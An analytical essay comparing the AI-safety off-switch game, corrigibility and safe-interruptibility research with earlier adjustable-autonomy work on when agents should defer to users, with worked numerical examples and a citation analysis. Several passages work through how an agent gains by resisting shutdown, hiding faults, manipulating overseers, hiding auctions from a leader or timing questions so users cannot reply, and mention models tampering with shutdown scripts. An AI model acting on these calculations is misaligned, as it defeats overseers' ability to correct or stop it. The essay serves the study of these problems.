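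| Robot's move | Human's choice: switch off | Human's choice: let it go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Act (*a*) | *U* | *U* |
| Wait (*w(a)*) | 0 | *U* |
| Switch itself off (*s*) | 0 | 0 |

The human's choice matters only in the middle row. A rational human lets the robot go ahead if *U* is zero or more and switches it off if *U* is negative, so waiting gives the robot either *U* or 0, whichever is larger. The robot's incentive to wait, written Δ, is the expected value of waiting minus that of its best alternative:

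$$\Delta = E[\max(U,0)] - \max(E[U],\,0)$$

By Theorem 1, Δ is never negative if the human is rational, and it is greater than zero if the robot thinks *U* could be either positive or negative.

If the action is good for her, she allows it, and the robot gets the same *U* it would have got by acting at once. If the action is bad for her, she stops it, and the result is 0 instead of a loss. Waiting is therefore never worse than acting at once, and it is never worse than switching off because the result is never below 0.

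Suppose the action is worth +20 or −12 with equal chance. If the robot acts at once, the expected value is 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 12 = 4. If it waits, a rational human prevents the action when it is worth −12, so the expected value is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0 = 10. Δ is therefore 10 − 4 = 6, which equals the harm she would prevent (12) multiplied by the chance that she needs to prevent it (0.5).

The theorem holds even for a very confident robot, but Δ shrinks. If the robot is 95% sure that the action is worth +20, acting scores 18.4 and waiting scores 19. Δ also depends on how far apart the possible values are:

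| Possible values, equally likely | Act | Wait | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| +6 or +2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| +20 or −12 | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| +104 or −96 | 4 | 52 | 48 |

An agent in an ordinary Markov decision process can replace an uncertain reward with its average and behave exactly as before. Such an agent would treat all three rows alike, since the average is 4 in each. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this shortcut assumes the agent can never learn more about its reward. The assumption fails when there is an off switch, because the agent can learn from the human's choice whether *U* is positive. They compare Theorem 1 to a standard result in decision theory, that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision.

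This works only if the human's choice depends on *U*. If lightning shut down half of all waiting robots at random, waiting would be worth 0.5 × 4 = 2 in the main example, and the robot would do better to act immediately.

### The same comparison in the 2002 model

Scerri's group writes A for acting without consulting the human and H for waiting for her decision. If she replies instantly and asking carries no penalty, their formulas reduce to comparing the agent's decision quality with hers, and the agent should ask if hers is higher.

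In the +20 or −12 example, the agent's decision quality is 4 and the human's is 10. The earlier worked example about how long to wait for a reply used the same values, but took them as inputs, as Scerri and colleagues do. In the off-switch game, the gap of 6 follows from what the robot doesn't know and from the human's ability to say no. The 2002 model can handle all three rows of the table above, but only if somebody enters 4, 10 and 52 by hand.

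Both models also make a similar assumption about the person. The office designers treated every reply as correct, and Theorem 1 requires a rational human. If she makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, waiting in the main example is worth 10 − 16*e*, which is more than 4 only if she is wrong less than 37.5% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analyse a more realistic version, in which she makes more mistakes when less is at stake. They give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the toddler an off switch. In the 2002 model this is an ordinary case in which the agent's decision quality is higher than the user's, so the best strategy is A.

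The two groups even describe the reason for deferring in similar terms. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that a cooperative agent has an incentive to defer when it is uncertain about another actor's preferences and that actor is good at choosing in line with them, a conclusion that is not specific to switches.

In the off-switch game, a robot gets the same payoff, *U*, whether it disables its off switch or goes ahead without asking. Being switched off has the same effect as having one proposal rejected, because the game ends there and the robot has no later plans to lose. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) describes a later version in which the robot can do nothing, act or defer to the human. In the paper, not deferring represents disabling the off switch. Without that interpretation, the same mathematics describes a program deciding whether to check with its user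 before acting.

This is a good reason to think that the earlier researchers anticipated the structure of the off-switch game, but weaker evidence that they recognized the problem the game was meant to represent, that a capable agent may have an incentive to disable its off switch.

### Horvitz's choice between acting, asking and doing nothing

The 2002 model differs from the off-switch game in that its agent weighs who would decide better but isn't necessarily unsure what the user wants. Horvitz's 1999 Microsoft Research paper, *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, describes an earlier calculation that includes this uncertainty. His calendar assistant, LookOut, used it to decide whether to help someone who had just opened an e-mail.

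LookOut first estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It used a text classifier, initially trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar, and it went on learning by watching the user. It then compared the expected utility of acting with that of doing nothing. If *p* is the probability that she has the goal in question, acting is worth

$$EU(\text{act}) = p\,u(\text{act, wanted}) + (1-p)\,u(\text{act, unwanted})$$

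and doing nothing has a formula of the same form. The two are equal at some threshold probability. Above it the assistant should act, and below it the assistant should leave her alone.

Horvitz then added a third option, which was to ask her. Asking is usually better than an unwanted action but worse than going straight ahead with a wanted one. That splits the single threshold into two. In this example, the utilities are invented:

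| | She wants an appointment | She doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 1 |

Acting is worth *p*, doing nothing is worth 1 − *p*, and asking is worth 0.8 whatever *p* is. The assistant should do nothing if *p* is below 20%, act if it is above 80%, and ask in between. If she is absorbed in other work and a question is worth only 0.6, the range for asking shrinks to between 40% and 60%. If a question is worth less than 0.5, the assistant should never ask.

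The off-switch example fits into this calculation directly. Let the action be worth +20 if she wants it and −12 if she doesn't, and let doing nothing be worth 0. Asking leads to the right outcome but loses 1 point for the interruption. The three options are then worth

- 20*p* − 12(1 − *p*) for acting
- 20*p* − 1 for asking
- 0 for doing nothing

The assistant should ask when *p* is between 5% and about 92%. As the penalty for asking falls towards zero, this range widens until it covers every probability. Asking is then never worse than either alternative, which is Theorem 1 for an action with two possible values.

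Horvitz doesn't discuss that limiting case, and he assigns a number to the value of asking instead of deriving it from the user's answer. Theorem 1 is more general because it covers any spread of possible values. But 17 years before the preprint of the off-switch game, Horvitz had published the idea that a program should defer because it is unsure what its user wants, along with a way to calculate when it should.

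Theorem 1 also depends on the robot being able to ask without penalty. With any penalty above zero, a sufficiently confident robot does better to act without asking. At a penalty of 1 point, the robot that is 95% sure scores 18.4 by acting and 18 by asking.

*The Off-Switch Game* also has a trade-off between deference and usefulness, but for a different reason. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes a fine balance in which a robot that is too certain has less incentive to let an irrational human switch it off, while one that is too uncertain always defers but is too inefficient to be useful. Questions are free in the game, so the inefficiency comes from the robot knowing too little to propose good actions. For LookOut's users, the problem was more direct because each unnecessary question interrupted their work.

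LookOut was also a working prototype. Microsoft Research's page about *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes a 1998 television commercial in which Horvitz demonstrated how the program decided when to start a dialogue and when to step in. Users could set the utilities or just the two thresholds. One of Horvitz's design principles was that users need an efficient way to start or terminate an automated service. The design therefore included an off switch, although he had no reason to ask whether the program would interfere with it.

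### Silence, interruptions and second opinions

LookOut and the Electric Elves had to handle situations that don't arise in the off-switch game, where one human always answers immediately and asking has no downside.

| | Off-switch game | 2002 model | LookOut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | *a* | A | Act |
| Leave the choice to the person | *w(a)* | H | Start a dialogue |
| Drop the action | *s* | No separate move | Do nothing |
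| Where the value of asking comes from | The human's veto | Designers' estimates | Default utilities, which users can change |
| Price of asking | None | Interruption and delay | Interruption |
| If nobody answers | Cannot happen | The agent can wait, postpone or decide | The assistant withdraws |

Silence changes the robot's choice more than the other omissions. Suppose the human in the main example replies with probability *r*, and the robot stays off if she says nothing. Waiting is then worth 10*r* points, compared with 4 for acting at once, so the robot does better to bypass her if she replies less than 40% of the time. If the robot instead goes ahead when she says nothing, waiting is worth 10*r* + 4(1 − *r*), which is never less than 4. A designer who wants the robot to consult her therefore has to decide how it should interpret silence, because treating silence as a refusal can give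 it a reason not to ask.

LookOut treated silence as a refusal. It asked its question and waited for a time that depended on how likely the user was to want the service. If the user didn't answer, it made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. The Fridays in the Electric Elves office often took silence as permission to decide. With the numbers in the main example, a robot that hears nothing should go ahead, because the action is worth 4 on average. If the chance that the action is good falls below 37.5%, its average value is negative and the robot should withdraw as LookOut did.

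Delay matters even if a reply is certain to come eventually. In the earlier worked example, which has the same 6-point gap, the agent should wait six minutes and then act. The off-switch game can represent the gap, but it can't be used to derive the six-minute wait because it doesn't model time.

The game also has only one human, while the agent in the 2002 model can choose whom to ask. Suppose the robot can ask either an expert who is always right but takes an average of an hour to answer, or her deputy, who is wrong 20% of the time but takes an average of five minutes. The deputy's decision is worth 10 − 16 × 0.2 = 6.8. With the same wait cost as before, asking the expert is worth at most 4.02. Asking the deputy and waiting up to 2.8 minutes is worth about 4.66, so the robot should ask the deputy despite the lower reliability.

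Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left these complications out to keep the model simple. They mention a second human as a possible extension and planned to study deferring to the human over a sequence of decisions. Their evidence consists of proofs and plots, whereas Scerri and colleagues had seen real users fail to reply. That experience explains why they gave so much attention to what happens after the agent asks, but it doesn't make their 2002 model more correct about the incentives in the game.

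Later safety researchers have added some of the same complications. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) extends the off-switch game to a sequence of decisions. At each step the agent chooses whether to act or ask, while the human chooses whether to trust or oversee it, and both asking and overseeing can carry a penalty. In a simulated grid with patches of lava, the agent learned to ask near the lava and act alone elsewhere. The human player learned to step in at the same places, and the resulting path never touched the lava. Overman and Bayati describe human attention as scarce and ask where to direct it, a question very close to the one Horvitz and Scerri's group started from.

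*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) adds a difficulty that the older calculations don't cover. A warehouse robot proposes to grab an item quickly from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed, so the grab would topple the stack, but the operator can't see this. For her, the grab is worth 430 on average if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't. She puts the chance of a damaged shelf at 30%, which makes the grab worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49, so she would let the robot go ahead if it asked. Asking loses 100 points, so the robot grabs the item without asking and topples the stack.

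The failure disappears if the robot and the operator both treat a request as a sign of danger, because the operator then stops the grab. The robot should ask if the chance that a veto would help exceeds the loss from asking divided by the harm averted, which is 100/840, or about 12%. The same ratio, with a loss of 1 and a harm of 12, gives the upper limit for asking in the LookOut example. The new element is that the request itself gives the operator information. In the 2002 model, the agent's choice to ask doesn't affect the quality of the user's decision.

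Tong presents the original off-switch game as a special case with one round and no private information on the human's side. That seems to be a mistake, since the robot in the original game is unsure what the human privately values. The original game does fit as a special case if the robot, rather than the human, has no private information and asking carries no penalty.

In both of these newer games, the human and the agent choose at the same moment, so an agent that has asked never has to work out how long to wait for her reply.

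### What the agent researchers claim

Within the multi-agent community, Mirsky and colleagues describe choosing when to act, ask, wait or transfer control as an established problem in adjustable autonomy, including when replies are slow and actions may already be under way. In support, they cite work by Scerri's group, later work by Schurr and colleagues on time-critical decisions, and Reuth Mirsky's own article about AI teammates that disobey.

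An established problem, meaning one that a field has defined and studied, can still be unsolved. Mirsky and colleagues credit the older research with explicit decision rules that account for decision quality, delay and the effect on a team. They also warn that guarantees proved for a model may fail if an agent misreads an instruction, lacks information or uses a tool with unexpected effects. They don't discuss the off-switch game or say that anyone had solved the problem of shutting down an agent that resists.

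Mirsky and colleagues discuss cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the framework from which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues developed the off-switch game. In it, a human and an agent pursue the same reward, but at first only the human knows what it is. Mirsky and colleagues call this a complementary perspective. They recommend it alongside their own community's methods and don't present it as a rediscovery of adjustable autonomy, so their report supports the narrower claim that researchers have long studied when an agent should defer.

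Their criticism of language-model researchers is much broader. They attribute a run of recent security incidents partly to a failure to consult the existing literature on agents, and cite the incident that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed in July 2026. They mean work on negotiation, trust and argumentation as well as adjustable autonomy. They don't explain how any of it would have prevented that incident, and they have an interest in the conclusion because they belong to the community whose work they recommend.

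## The case that the off-switch problem is a different one

Researchers on adjustable autonomy study when an agent should hand a decision to a person. Safety researchers study whether an agent would accept a person's correction even if it kept the agent from reaching its goal. An agent can misjudge when to hand over a decision without resisting correction. Tambe's agent, Friday, wrongly cancelled a meeting with the director of his division, but it did nothing to stop the group from replacing its decision trees afterwards. A more capable agent could have excellent judgement about when to ask and still have a reason to keep its designers from changing its goals.

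People who consider the off-switch problem distinct from adjustable autonomy can accept that the mathematics is similar. They object that the earlier researchers assumed an agent would obey a person's answer, whereas safety researchers want to know why a capable agent would.

### Why a chess robot would resist being switched off

*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a March 2008 talk, describes a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot chooses whichever actions serve that goal best. It cannot play chess once someone switches it off, so it rates any action that lets this happen very low and will try to prevent it. The argument works for almost any goal and any method of building the robot.

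In an invented example, the robot expects to play 1,000 more games if it stays on, but there is a 10% chance that its owner will switch it off for good today. On average, it would lose 100 games. If it can block the switch in the time it takes to play ten games, it gains 90 games on average.

This doesn't make resistance inevitable. Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the paper behind the talk, defines a "drive" as a tendency that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract it.

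The argument also applies only to sufficiently advanced systems. To have this incentive, an agent needs a model in which people can switch it off and an action that makes them less likely to do so. Friday had neither. Its states recorded who had control of the decision, where the user was and what had happened to the meeting, but not whether Friday itself was running. Agents built on language models can have both. In tests since 2025, some models have tampered with a shutdown script to finish a task, although how often they did so depended heavily on the wording of their instructions.

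### Designing an agent that accepts a shutdown button

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, looked for a way to set an agent's goals so that it would have no reason to resist. Their model has three steps. The agent acts, its programmers press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. They wanted an agent that would

- shut down if the programmers press the button
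- have no incentive to prevent them from pressing it
- have no incentive to press it itself or to make them press it
- build other agents only if those agents also obey shutdown commands
- pursue its normal goals in every other respect.

An obvious design is to reward the agent for its normal work if nobody presses the button, and for shutting down if somebody does. The difficulty is choosing the size of the second reward. Suppose, with invented numbers, that normal work is worth 10 points and there is a 50% chance that the programmers will press the button. The agent can hide a fault from them, which lowers that chance to 10% but also lowers the value of its work to 9. If shutting down is worth $c$ points, the two options are worth

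- 0.5 × 10 + 0.5*c* for behaving normally
- 0.9 × 9 + 0.1*c* for hiding the fault.

Hiding the fault scores higher if $c$ is below 7.75. The agent could also alarm the programmers on purpose, which again lowers the value of its work to 9 but raises the chance of a press to 90%. This scores higher than behaving normally if $c$ is above 10.25. Soares and colleagues prove in general that the agent has a reason to prevent the press if the reward is too small and to cause one if it is too large.

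Any reward between 7.75 and 10.25 avoids both problems here, but the range shrinks as manipulation gets easier. If either trick lowers the value of the work by only 0.1 points, the reward must be between about 9.78 and 10.03. A reward of exactly 10 is always safe in this example, because the agent then does equally well whether or not anyone presses the button.

The right reward also changes as the agent's prospects change. An agent that wins the lottery can suddenly do far more with its time, so a shutdown reward that used to be large enough no longer is. Soares and colleagues therefore examine a correction term that adjusts the reward automatically, based on an idea of Stuart Armstrong's called utility indifference. In words, the agent's score after a press is

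$$\text{shutdown score} + E[\text{normal score} \mid \text{no press}] - E[\text{shutdown score} \mid \text{press}]$$

After a press, the agent scores on average what it would have scored without one. It shuts down when someone presses the button, and it won't give up any points to change the chance of a press.

But the design still fails. Suppose the agent writes the software for heavy machinery on a building site. It will not accept any inconvenience to make the machinery obey the shutdown button too, because the correction term compensates it no matter how badly a shutdown would go.

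The agent may also press its own button. Suppose it scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so watching the coin is worth 5. If it instead builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, and the normal score without a press is always 10. The correction term gives the agent 10 after a press as well, so building the arm is worth 10, even though it doesn't affect how the coin lands.

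The central result of *Corrigibility* is that none of the proposals it examines meets all five requirements. The research on the Electric Elves does not address these failures, since it never covered what an agent would do to a shutdown button.

### Interruptions during learning

An agent that learns from experience may learn to avoid situations where people interrupt it. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied this problem in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' summary, they model the off switch as an interruption that forces the agent to change its policy. They show that "off-policy" learning methods can still learn the best policy for their reward, as if nobody had interrupted them, if the frequency of interruptions is kept within certain limits.

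An off-policy method learns how good the best available action is, even when the agent takes a different one. In an invented example, a hospital robot can take a short corridor or a long one. The long corridor is worth 8. Halfway down the short one, the robot can carry on, which is worth 10, or turn back, which is worth 4. Half the time, nurses make it turn back.

A method that averages over what happens values the short corridor at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7, so the robot learns to take the long one, where no nurse interrupts it. An off-policy method values the short corridor at 10, because carrying on is the best action there, so the robot keeps using that corridor and the nurses can keep turning the robot back. The frequency of interruptions matters because a robot that was turned back every time could never learn that carrying on is worth 10.

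This result is about learning, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call it complementary to their own work on when the best policy would let a person switch the agent off. As Scerri and colleagues describe them, the redesigned Fridays planned from estimates of rewards and reply times instead of learning from each interruption, so they did not have this problem.

### Four cases

The models differ most clearly in how the agent behaves when a person says stop, says nothing or makes mistakes, and when the agent can interfere with her ability to respond. The table's shutdown-button column describes an agent with the correction term.

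| Case | 2002 model | Off-switch game | Shutdown button |
|---|---|---|---|
| She says stop | Obeys, if it asked her | Obeys, if it chose to wait | Shuts down |
| She says nothing | Usually decides in the end | Cannot happen | Carries on with its normal goals |
| She errs at random | Stops asking if her decisions are worse than its own | Stops waiting at the same point | Shuts down even if the press was a mistake |
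| The agent can interfere | Has no such action | Can bypass her | Has no incentive in simple cases, but has one in others |

If a user answers Friday's question by telling it not to cancel a meeting, Friday doesn't cancel it, because in the 2002 model any reply becomes the decision. The designers built in this obedience, so the agent never has to calculate whether to obey.

The off-switch game also assumes some obedience. Once the robot has chosen to wait, the human's choice takes effect and the robot can't reverse it. Theorem 1 concerns the robot's earlier choice of whether to let the human decide. The 2002 agent also calculates whether to ask, but acting without asking has less serious consequences in the office. If a user's Friday agent postponed a meeting without asking, she could still phone her colleagues or change the meeting by hand, whereas a robot that disables its off switch takes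 away the human's ability to overrule it.

In other ways, the older model's obedience is narrow. The person with control can answer the agent, but nobody can interrupt an agent that hasn't asked. A "stop" also settles only one decision, and the agent keeps running. Soares and colleagues agree that programmers can easily make a simple agent shut down at the press of a button. In their view, the problem begins when an agent can consider disabling the shutdown code, physically guarding the button, manipulating the people who might press it, or building new agents without buttons.

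Silence is a harder case for the safety models. The 2002 agent usually waits for a while and then decides. A user can forbid it to act without an answer, but then everyone has to wait for one. In the earlier timing example, this rule lowers the expected score from 4.02 to −710 if the user takes an hour on average to reply. The rule makes more sense if a wrong action, such as deleting the only copy of a file, would do far more harm than a long delay.

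The off-switch game does not model silence from the human. When an agent has a shutdown button, silence just means that nobody has pressed it, so the agent keeps working. If the programmers are asleep, the agent has as much freedom as a Friday whose time limit has run out.

### When the human makes mistakes

In the main example of the off-switch game, where acting at once is worth 4, the robot does better to bypass the human if she is wrong more than 37.5% of the time. If $e$ is her error rate, she allows a good action with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*, so waiting for her decision is worth

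$$0.5 \times 20(1-e) + 0.5 \times (-12)e = 10 - 16e$$

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* gives the general version, which needs only five numbers: the chance that the action is good, its average value when good and when bad, and the chance that the human chooses correctly in each case.

The limit falls quickly as the robot becomes more confident. If the possible values remain +20 and −12, and the robot thinks the action is good with probability $p$, it should wait only if

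$$e < \frac{12(1-p)}{12+8p}$$

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Highest error rate at which it should still wait |
|---|---|
| 50% | 37.5% |
| 80% | 13% |
| 95% | 3% |
| 100% | 0% |

The last row is an instance of Corollary 1 in *The Off-Switch Game*. If the robot is certain what the action is worth, waiting is optimal only if the human never makes a mistake. The toddler in the self-driving car belongs near the bottom of the table, because the car has little doubt that it should drive safely to preschool.

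The 2002 model gives the same results if designers enter 10 − 16*e* as the human's decision quality. In this respect, it is closer to the off-switch game than either is to the shutdown button, where an agent that follows the correction term shuts down after a press whether or not the press was wise.

The safer behaviour depends on how well the robot can judge people. Suppose it thinks the human is wrong 40% of the time, when the true figure is 10%. It estimates that asking her is worth 3.6, so it acts without asking, when asking would have been worth 8.4. The shutdown button avoids this mistake, but it would also let a toddler stop a self-driving car on a motorway.

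A robot has another reason to bypass a fallible human if it can learn the action's value without asking them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this an important limitation of their game, in which the human's decision is the only new information. A robot with another source of information might disable its off switch, find out whether the action is good and then decide. In the main example, doing this is worth 10, compared with 8.4 for asking a human who is wrong 10% of the time.

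Soares and colleagues had already argued that uncertainty about goals is not enough to make an agent accept correction. They describe programmers who tell an agent to maximise everyone's "internal satisfaction" and expect to correct it by saying that they are dissatisfied. The agent is unsure what satisfies people, so it investigates whether opiates or stimulants work better. It would still resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop the drugging, because it has no doubt about the goal itself. The robot in the off-switch game is supposed to avoid this by treating the human's choice as evidence of what she really wants, but that works only if its designers have correctly represented how her choice relates to what she wants.

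### When the agent can interfere

None of the actions in the 2002 model removes a person's ability to answer, but the older calculation could favor such an action if one were added. Suppose an auctioneer agent has to choose a speaker and estimates that its own choice is worth 8 points and the team leader's is worth 6. The real office had a tool that let people watch auctions and intervene. If there is a 25% chance that the leader will step in, the expected score is 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 6 = 7.5. If the agent could also hide the auction from the leader, at a penalty of 0.1 points, its own choice would always stand and the score would be 7.9, so it would hide the auction.

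Given one extra action, an agent that follows the old formulas therefore behaves in the way that worries safety researchers. This supports the view that the earlier researchers had the right mathematics. It is also the best evidence that they had not solved the off-switch problem, because nothing in the formulas discourages the agent from hiding the auction if it thinks it is the better judge.

Users could have forbidden this particular action, but a ban covers only the actions that somebody has thought of. Soares and colleagues make a similar objection to penalties for deception, which would encourage a capable agent to look for ways to influence its programmers that fall outside the definition of deception. They compare such penalties to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns the bread, when the designer should fix the heating coil instead.

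Under some rules, even the original actions can keep a person out of a decision. Suppose an agent must ask its user and wait five minutes before it acts, and that it again values its own decision at 8 and hers at 6. If it asks while she is at her desk, she has a 90% chance of replying in time, and the expected score is 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 8 = 6.2. If it waits to ask until she is driving, the chance falls to 10% and the expected score rises to 7.8. The agent can therefore raise its score without breaking the rule by asking when she is unlikely to reply.

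The Fridays had no reason to do this, because their designers rated the user's decisions as about equal to the agent's or much better. The safety models include agents that rate themselves more highly. In the off-switch game, one of the robot's three moves is to bypass the human. One of the five requirements in *Corrigibility* is that the agent have no incentive to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed.

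### A human modelled as a chance event

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also remark that a robot has no reason to wait if it treats the human as a chance event, like a lightning strike, that stops its action with a fixed probability whatever the action is worth. This seems to count against the older work.

The 2002 model also treats the human's reply as a chance event, but only the timing is random. Designers enter the quality of her decision separately, and if they enter 10 for her and 4 for the agent, the agent has a good reason to wait.

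In the main example, approving at random is worth at most 4, so her decisions can be worth 10 only if they depend on what the action is worth. By entering 10, the designers assume the dependence that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues represent explicitly. The remark therefore shows only that the older agent's reason to defer rests on a number somebody else supplied, not that the agent has no reason to defer.

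That number may stop being accurate. If a busy user starts approving every request without reading it, her decisions are worth only 4, but an agent that still has them at 10 in its model will keep asking. A robot in the off-switch game would make the same mistake if its designers had programmed it to assume that the human is rational. The agent does not check in either model whether the person is still paying attention.

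### A rational human who cannot see everything

Theorem 1 also requires the human to know what the robot's action is worth. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) drops that assumption. In its version, the human and the assistant still receive the same payoff, but each may know something the other doesn't.

In one of their examples, a user asks an assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant writes a script that suits either the older version ("legacy" code) or the newer one ("modern" code), and only the assistant can tell which. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the script is worth 0, and running it has these values:

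| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user has to decide without knowing the type of code. On version 1.0, running the script is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0 it is worth 2, so she agrees. The expected payoff is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.

The best plan is for the assistant to run legacy code without asking and to ask only about modern code. Legacy code is then worth 1 on average, and modern code is worth 2.5 because the user refuses it on version 1.0 and accepts it on version 2.0, so the expected payoff is 1.75. The assistant therefore bypasses the user half the time, even though its goals match hers exactly, she is perfectly rational, and asking her carries no penalty.

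The obvious remedy is to let the assistant tell her what it knows. If it can say which type of code it has written, she can run only the scripts that suit her system, for an average payoff of (3 + 5)/4 = 2, and the assistant can always ask. Garber and colleagues prove that always asking is optimal whenever the assistant can pass on everything it observes. But if it can pass on only part, letting it communicate more sometimes makes it ask less often.

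Giving the user more information can have the same effect. In a variant of the example with three operating system versions, the user initially sees only the first digit of the version number. The best plan is then for the assistant to always ask, which is worth 1. If she can see the whole number, the best plan is worth 4/3, but the assistant then runs one type of code without asking.

This weakens the off-switch game's reassurance, but it is weaker evidence that the game and adjustable autonomy address different problems. "Avoiding shutdown" in the example means running a harmless kind of script without permission. The 2002 comparison leads to the same plan if designers know how the user will choose. The assistant should act on legacy code, where its own decision is worth 1 and the user's is worth −0.5, and ask about modern code, where the values are 0 and 2.5.

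Garber and colleagues argue that someone could object even to a plan that gives the user the highest possible payoff, because the payoff may leave out some of what she wants. For example, she might value being asked before a program deletes her files, even when asking leads to a slightly worse result on average.

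## How often AI safety papers cite this work, and the explanations for it

None of the 13 references in *The Off-Switch Game* is to research on adjustable autonomy, though the paper's central comparison closely resembles calculations that Horvitz and Scerri's group had published by 2002. People who know the older work may see the omission as neglect, but it could have many causes, and one reference list can't show how often AI safety papers cite this research.

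### What the reference lists contain

| Subject of the 13 references | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings and public debate about AI | 5 | Alan Turing's 1951 radio lecture, Omohundro's paper on AI drives |
| Shutdown and interruption | 2 | *Corrigibility*, *Safely Interruptible Agents* |
| Machines that help people | 2 | A model of digital assistants |
| Incentives in firms and contracts | 3 | Steven Kerr's 1975 article on rewarding the wrong behaviour |
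| General AI | 1 | The textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig |

The work on digital assistants is from *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014). The other work on helpful machines is *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), by the same four Berkeley researchers who wrote about the off switch. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* sets out the framework from which they developed the off-switch game. It sorts related work into three categories, none of which includes adjustable autonomy: methods that infer a person's goals from their behaviour, research on choosing good teaching examples, and economists' models of employers and employees.

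The next table adds works from the other side, so that it shows who cites whom in both directions.

| Work | Adjustable autonomy | Assistance models | Supervisory control | Shutdown and corrigibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scerri and colleagues, 2002 | Yes | Yes, including LookOut | Nothing by Sheridan | Too early |
| Fern and colleagues, 2014 | One later paper on the Electric Elves | Yes | No | No |
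| *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2016 | Not in its related work | Fern and colleagues | Not in its related work | Not in its related work |
| *The Off-Switch Game*, 2016 | No | Fern and colleagues | No | Yes |
| Mirsky and colleagues, 2026 | Yes | Yes | The ten-level scale | No |

Only two of these are safety papers, too few to support a claim about the field. If two safety papers drawn at random did not cite adjustable autonomy, the true share of safety papers that do could still be as high as 78%, at 95% confidence. With ten such papers, that upper limit would fall to 26%, and it would take 59 to bring it below 5%. These two papers are also not a random sample, since the same people wrote both in the same year.

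A fair count would have to include *Corrigibility* and *Safely Interruptible Agents*, which other groups wrote, and newer work such as *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. Without such a count, we can say only that the safety paper that most resembles the older work does not cite it, and neither does the related-work discussion in that paper's immediate predecessor.

### An indirect link to the Electric Elves

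The off-switch paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues is only two citations away from the Electric Elves. It cites Fern and colleagues, who discuss the Elves and cite a 2005 paper about them by Pradeep Varakantham, Rajiv Maheswaran and Milind Tambe.

A safety researcher who followed that link would learn very little of what Scerri's group found about adjustable autonomy. Fern and colleagues mention that the Elves reschedule meetings and that their designers used a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP in which the agent can't see the whole state. Fern and colleagues considered this method too complex to implement as a baseline for their own tests. They don't mention handing decisions to users, taking them back, or the user constraints.

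Fern and colleagues also cite Horvitz's 1998 work on guessing whether a spreadsheet user needs help, but not the 1999 paper in which LookOut chooses between acting, asking and doing nothing. So the list includes work from both of the older research groups, but not the paper from each group that most resembles the off-switch game.

Fern's own model assumes that the person stays in charge. The assistant watches what she does, guesses her goal and may offer help. In one test, it suggested three folders to a simulated user who was looking for a file. She accepted a suggestion if it shortened her path and otherwise carried on. She needed 1.23 clicks on average, compared with 1.37 for the existing program and 2.6 for the default in Windows. A bad suggestion did little harm because she could ignore it, so the assistant never had to decide whether to hand her a decision or how long to wait for her.

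### What agent researchers cite

Citations in the other direction are easier to find. The 2002 article's 38 references include "Principles of Metareasoning" (1989), by Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald. Russell later co-wrote both Berkeley safety papers.

Metareasoning is reasoning about which computations are worth doing. In an invented example, a program's best move so far is worth 4 points. Another three seconds of search would raise the expected value to 6, but each second loses half a point. Searching is therefore worth 6 − 1.5 = 4.5 points, so the program should continue.

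Scerri and colleagues point out that adjustable autonomy resembles metareasoning if the agent treats a person as a computation it can run. The analogy fails because metareasoning assumes that every computation returns a result on time, while a person may not answer. Suppose the agent already has 4 points and can ask someone instead of searching. As with searching, a result would raise the 4 points to 6, and the delay loses 1.5 points. If she replies only 60% of the time, asking is worth 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 4 − 1.5 = 3.7 points, so the agent should settle for 4. It should ask only if she replies more than 75% of the time.

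They add that metareasoning fits a sequence of computations into a fixed amount of time, whereas their agents can gain more time by postponing the meeting. They conclude that the existing algorithms would not work for their problem.

The 2002 article and the off-switch paper have no references in common, and their reference lists share only two authors, Russell and the economist Jean Tirole. The 2002 article cites Tirole for a game theory textbook, and the off-switch paper cites him for an article about contracts.

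Agent researchers still cite the Berkeley group. Mirsky and colleagues' 158 references include *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, as well as safety-related research on learning from human preferences and on language models that flatter their users. But they cite nothing on the off-switch game, corrigibility or safe interruption, even though they discuss when an agent should refuse or transfer control.

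In these works, therefore, the agent researchers cite the Berkeley group but are not cited in return. This finding rests on very few cases, and publication dates explain part of it. Russell and Wefald wrote too early to cite an article from 2002, so only the two 2016 papers could have cited it.

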